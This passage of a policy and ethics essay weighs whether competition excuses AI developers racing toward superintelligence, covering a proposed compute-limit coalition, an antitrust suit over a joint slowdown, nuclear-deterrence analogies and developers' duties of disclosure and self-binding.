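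The coalition would ban any training run that used more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, and would have to approve and monitor runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Inspectors would find existing AI chips and track new ones, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility. People could still use existing AI models.

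The coalition would also restrict some research, which is the most controversial part of the plan. Each year, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third of what it was. After five years at that rate, developers could match a model that now takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations with about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup>, too few for the coalition to monitor. Restricting research would also reduce the sudden leap that Bostrom fears. But governments would have to monitor thousands or tens of thousands of researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

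States that broke the rules would face sanctions, and the coalition could go further and disrupt their projects. According to the proposal, this system could help authoritarian governments, but the present course is worse because it could leave the most powerful technology ever made in the hands of one to ten people. People would also keep dying during a long halt, more than 1.2 billion in 20 years at the present rate, though the specialized AI that the plan allows might help save some.

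The proposal also concedes that the political will doesn't exist yet. In a second essay, published on November 30, 2026, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary. He would pause as soon as possible to show China that the offer was serious. He would resume only if negotiations failed, and then as slowly as possible.

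Lifland's plan is risky if China uses the pause to catch up. But whether an agreement is possible depends partly on what the leading companies do. If a developer predicts that every agreement will fail while racing hard enough to frighten the other side, it can't use that failure as part of its excuse for going ahead.

### A lawsuit over slowing down

Companies that try to slow down together may also break the law. On September 18, 2026, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google, and asked to represent other subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they endorsed Amodei's essay, and that slower progress would give customers less for their money. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) describes the complaint.

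Competition law normally protects customers from rivals who agree to hold back a better product. That makes sense for phones, but a reckless AI race could kill chatbot subscribers. The plaintiffs have a stronger argument about who should have authority over AI safety. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. A secret deal among four companies would be a poor substitute for public rules.

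The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks, while Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one before starting work on safety. President Trump has rejected the calls for regulation. So antitrust law may be a real obstacle to a joint slowdown, but companies can cite it as an excuse only if they have tried to get that obstacle removed. The law also doesn't stop any company from slowing down alone.

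### Nuclear deterrence

Amodei compares a possible speed limit on self-improving AI with Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country its deterrent, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Nuclear states defend deterrence much as AI companies defend going ahead. They keep their weapons because their rivals have them, and this endangers people who have no part in the quarrel. In 2022 the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. Most would die because soot would block sunlight and ruin harvests, and many of the dead would be in neutral countries.

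The philosopher Gregory Kavka defended nuclear deterrence in a 1980 article. He argued that when every option might lead to disaster and nobody has reliable probabilities, it is rational to pick the option that makes disaster least likely. On this view, an American government could reasonably keep its nuclear weapons if it thought unilateral disarmament was more likely to lead to Soviet domination than deterrence was to lead to nuclear war. Kavka also thought that a state may endanger innocent people if the danger is not out of proportion to the harm that doing so prevents.

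Douglas Lackey objected in *Missiles and Morals* (1982) that an attack on a disarmed country would kill far fewer people than a war between two armed ones. With invented figures, if staying armed carries a 2% chance of a war that kills five billion people, the expected deaths are 100 million. If disarming carries a 10% chance of an attack that kills 200 million, the expected deaths are 20 million. Disarming could then be better even though it made disaster five times as likely.

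This objection doesn't apply to superintelligence, because a rival's failed launch would kill as many people as one's own. In that respect, AI companies have a better case than nuclear states. But nuclear deterrence succeeds when nobody uses the weapons, and nobody has since 1945. AI companies intend to launch what they build, so their race can't settle into a standoff unless they agree to stop.

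Henry Shue rejected this whole way of reasoning. In a 2004 essay on liberalism and weapons of mass destruction, he argued that a state committed to the rights of individuals can't justify weapons that kill indiscriminately. His view explains why someone in a neutral country has a complaint better than Lackey's does, since she isn't threatening anyone and gets no say. It is also very demanding, because a state that accepted it might have to disarm while its enemies stayed armed.

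The International Court of Justice came close to Shue's position in 1996 but did not adopt it. In an advisory opinion, it found that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally break the law of armed conflict. But it could not decide whether this held in an extreme case of self-defense, when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this, and the president cast the deciding vote. The court also declined to rule on the policy of deterrence.

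Even the case that the court left open, that of a state defending its existence, would be of little use to an AI company. A government could come closer, if it had good reason to think that a rival's superintelligence would destroy it. But the judges agreed unanimously that states must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and bring those negotiations to a conclusion, a duty that applied even to states with dangerous rivals.

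### What a developer would still owe

Even a developer that lowers the risk by taking part endangers everyone, so it owes them the means to check its excuse. It would have to publish its estimates of its own risk and its rivals', and disclose every serious loss of control. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators offices, badges and company laptops to watch its safety work from inside, and Altman has said that OpenAI will do the same. This is better than testing a finished model, provided the evaluators can tell the public what they find.

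A developer that goes ahead because rivals haven't agreed to limits must also keep seeking that agreement, not just praise the idea. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "pacing" AI is easy to support because nobody knows what it would mean in practice. Amodei's second essay on pacing goes further and proposes a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, as Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company that meant to seek agreement would say exactly which limits it would accept, how others could verify them, and which rivals would have to accept them too.

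Until there is an agreement, competition excuses a developer only for moving as fast as it must to stay ahead of a more dangerous rival. If the developer could slow down for six months and keep its lead, competition would not excuse a refusal to do so.

A company that goes ahead because of its rivals has to stop when they do. In the example, the careful company's 10% risk was defensible only because the alternative was a rival launching at 20%. Once the rival gives up, the company no longer has that excuse for endangering everyone. Stopping then would be hard, because the company would be the only one left able to collect the prize. It would therefore need to bind itself beforehand, for instance by giving a regulator the power to shut down its training runs once inspectors confirm that its rivals have stopped theirs.
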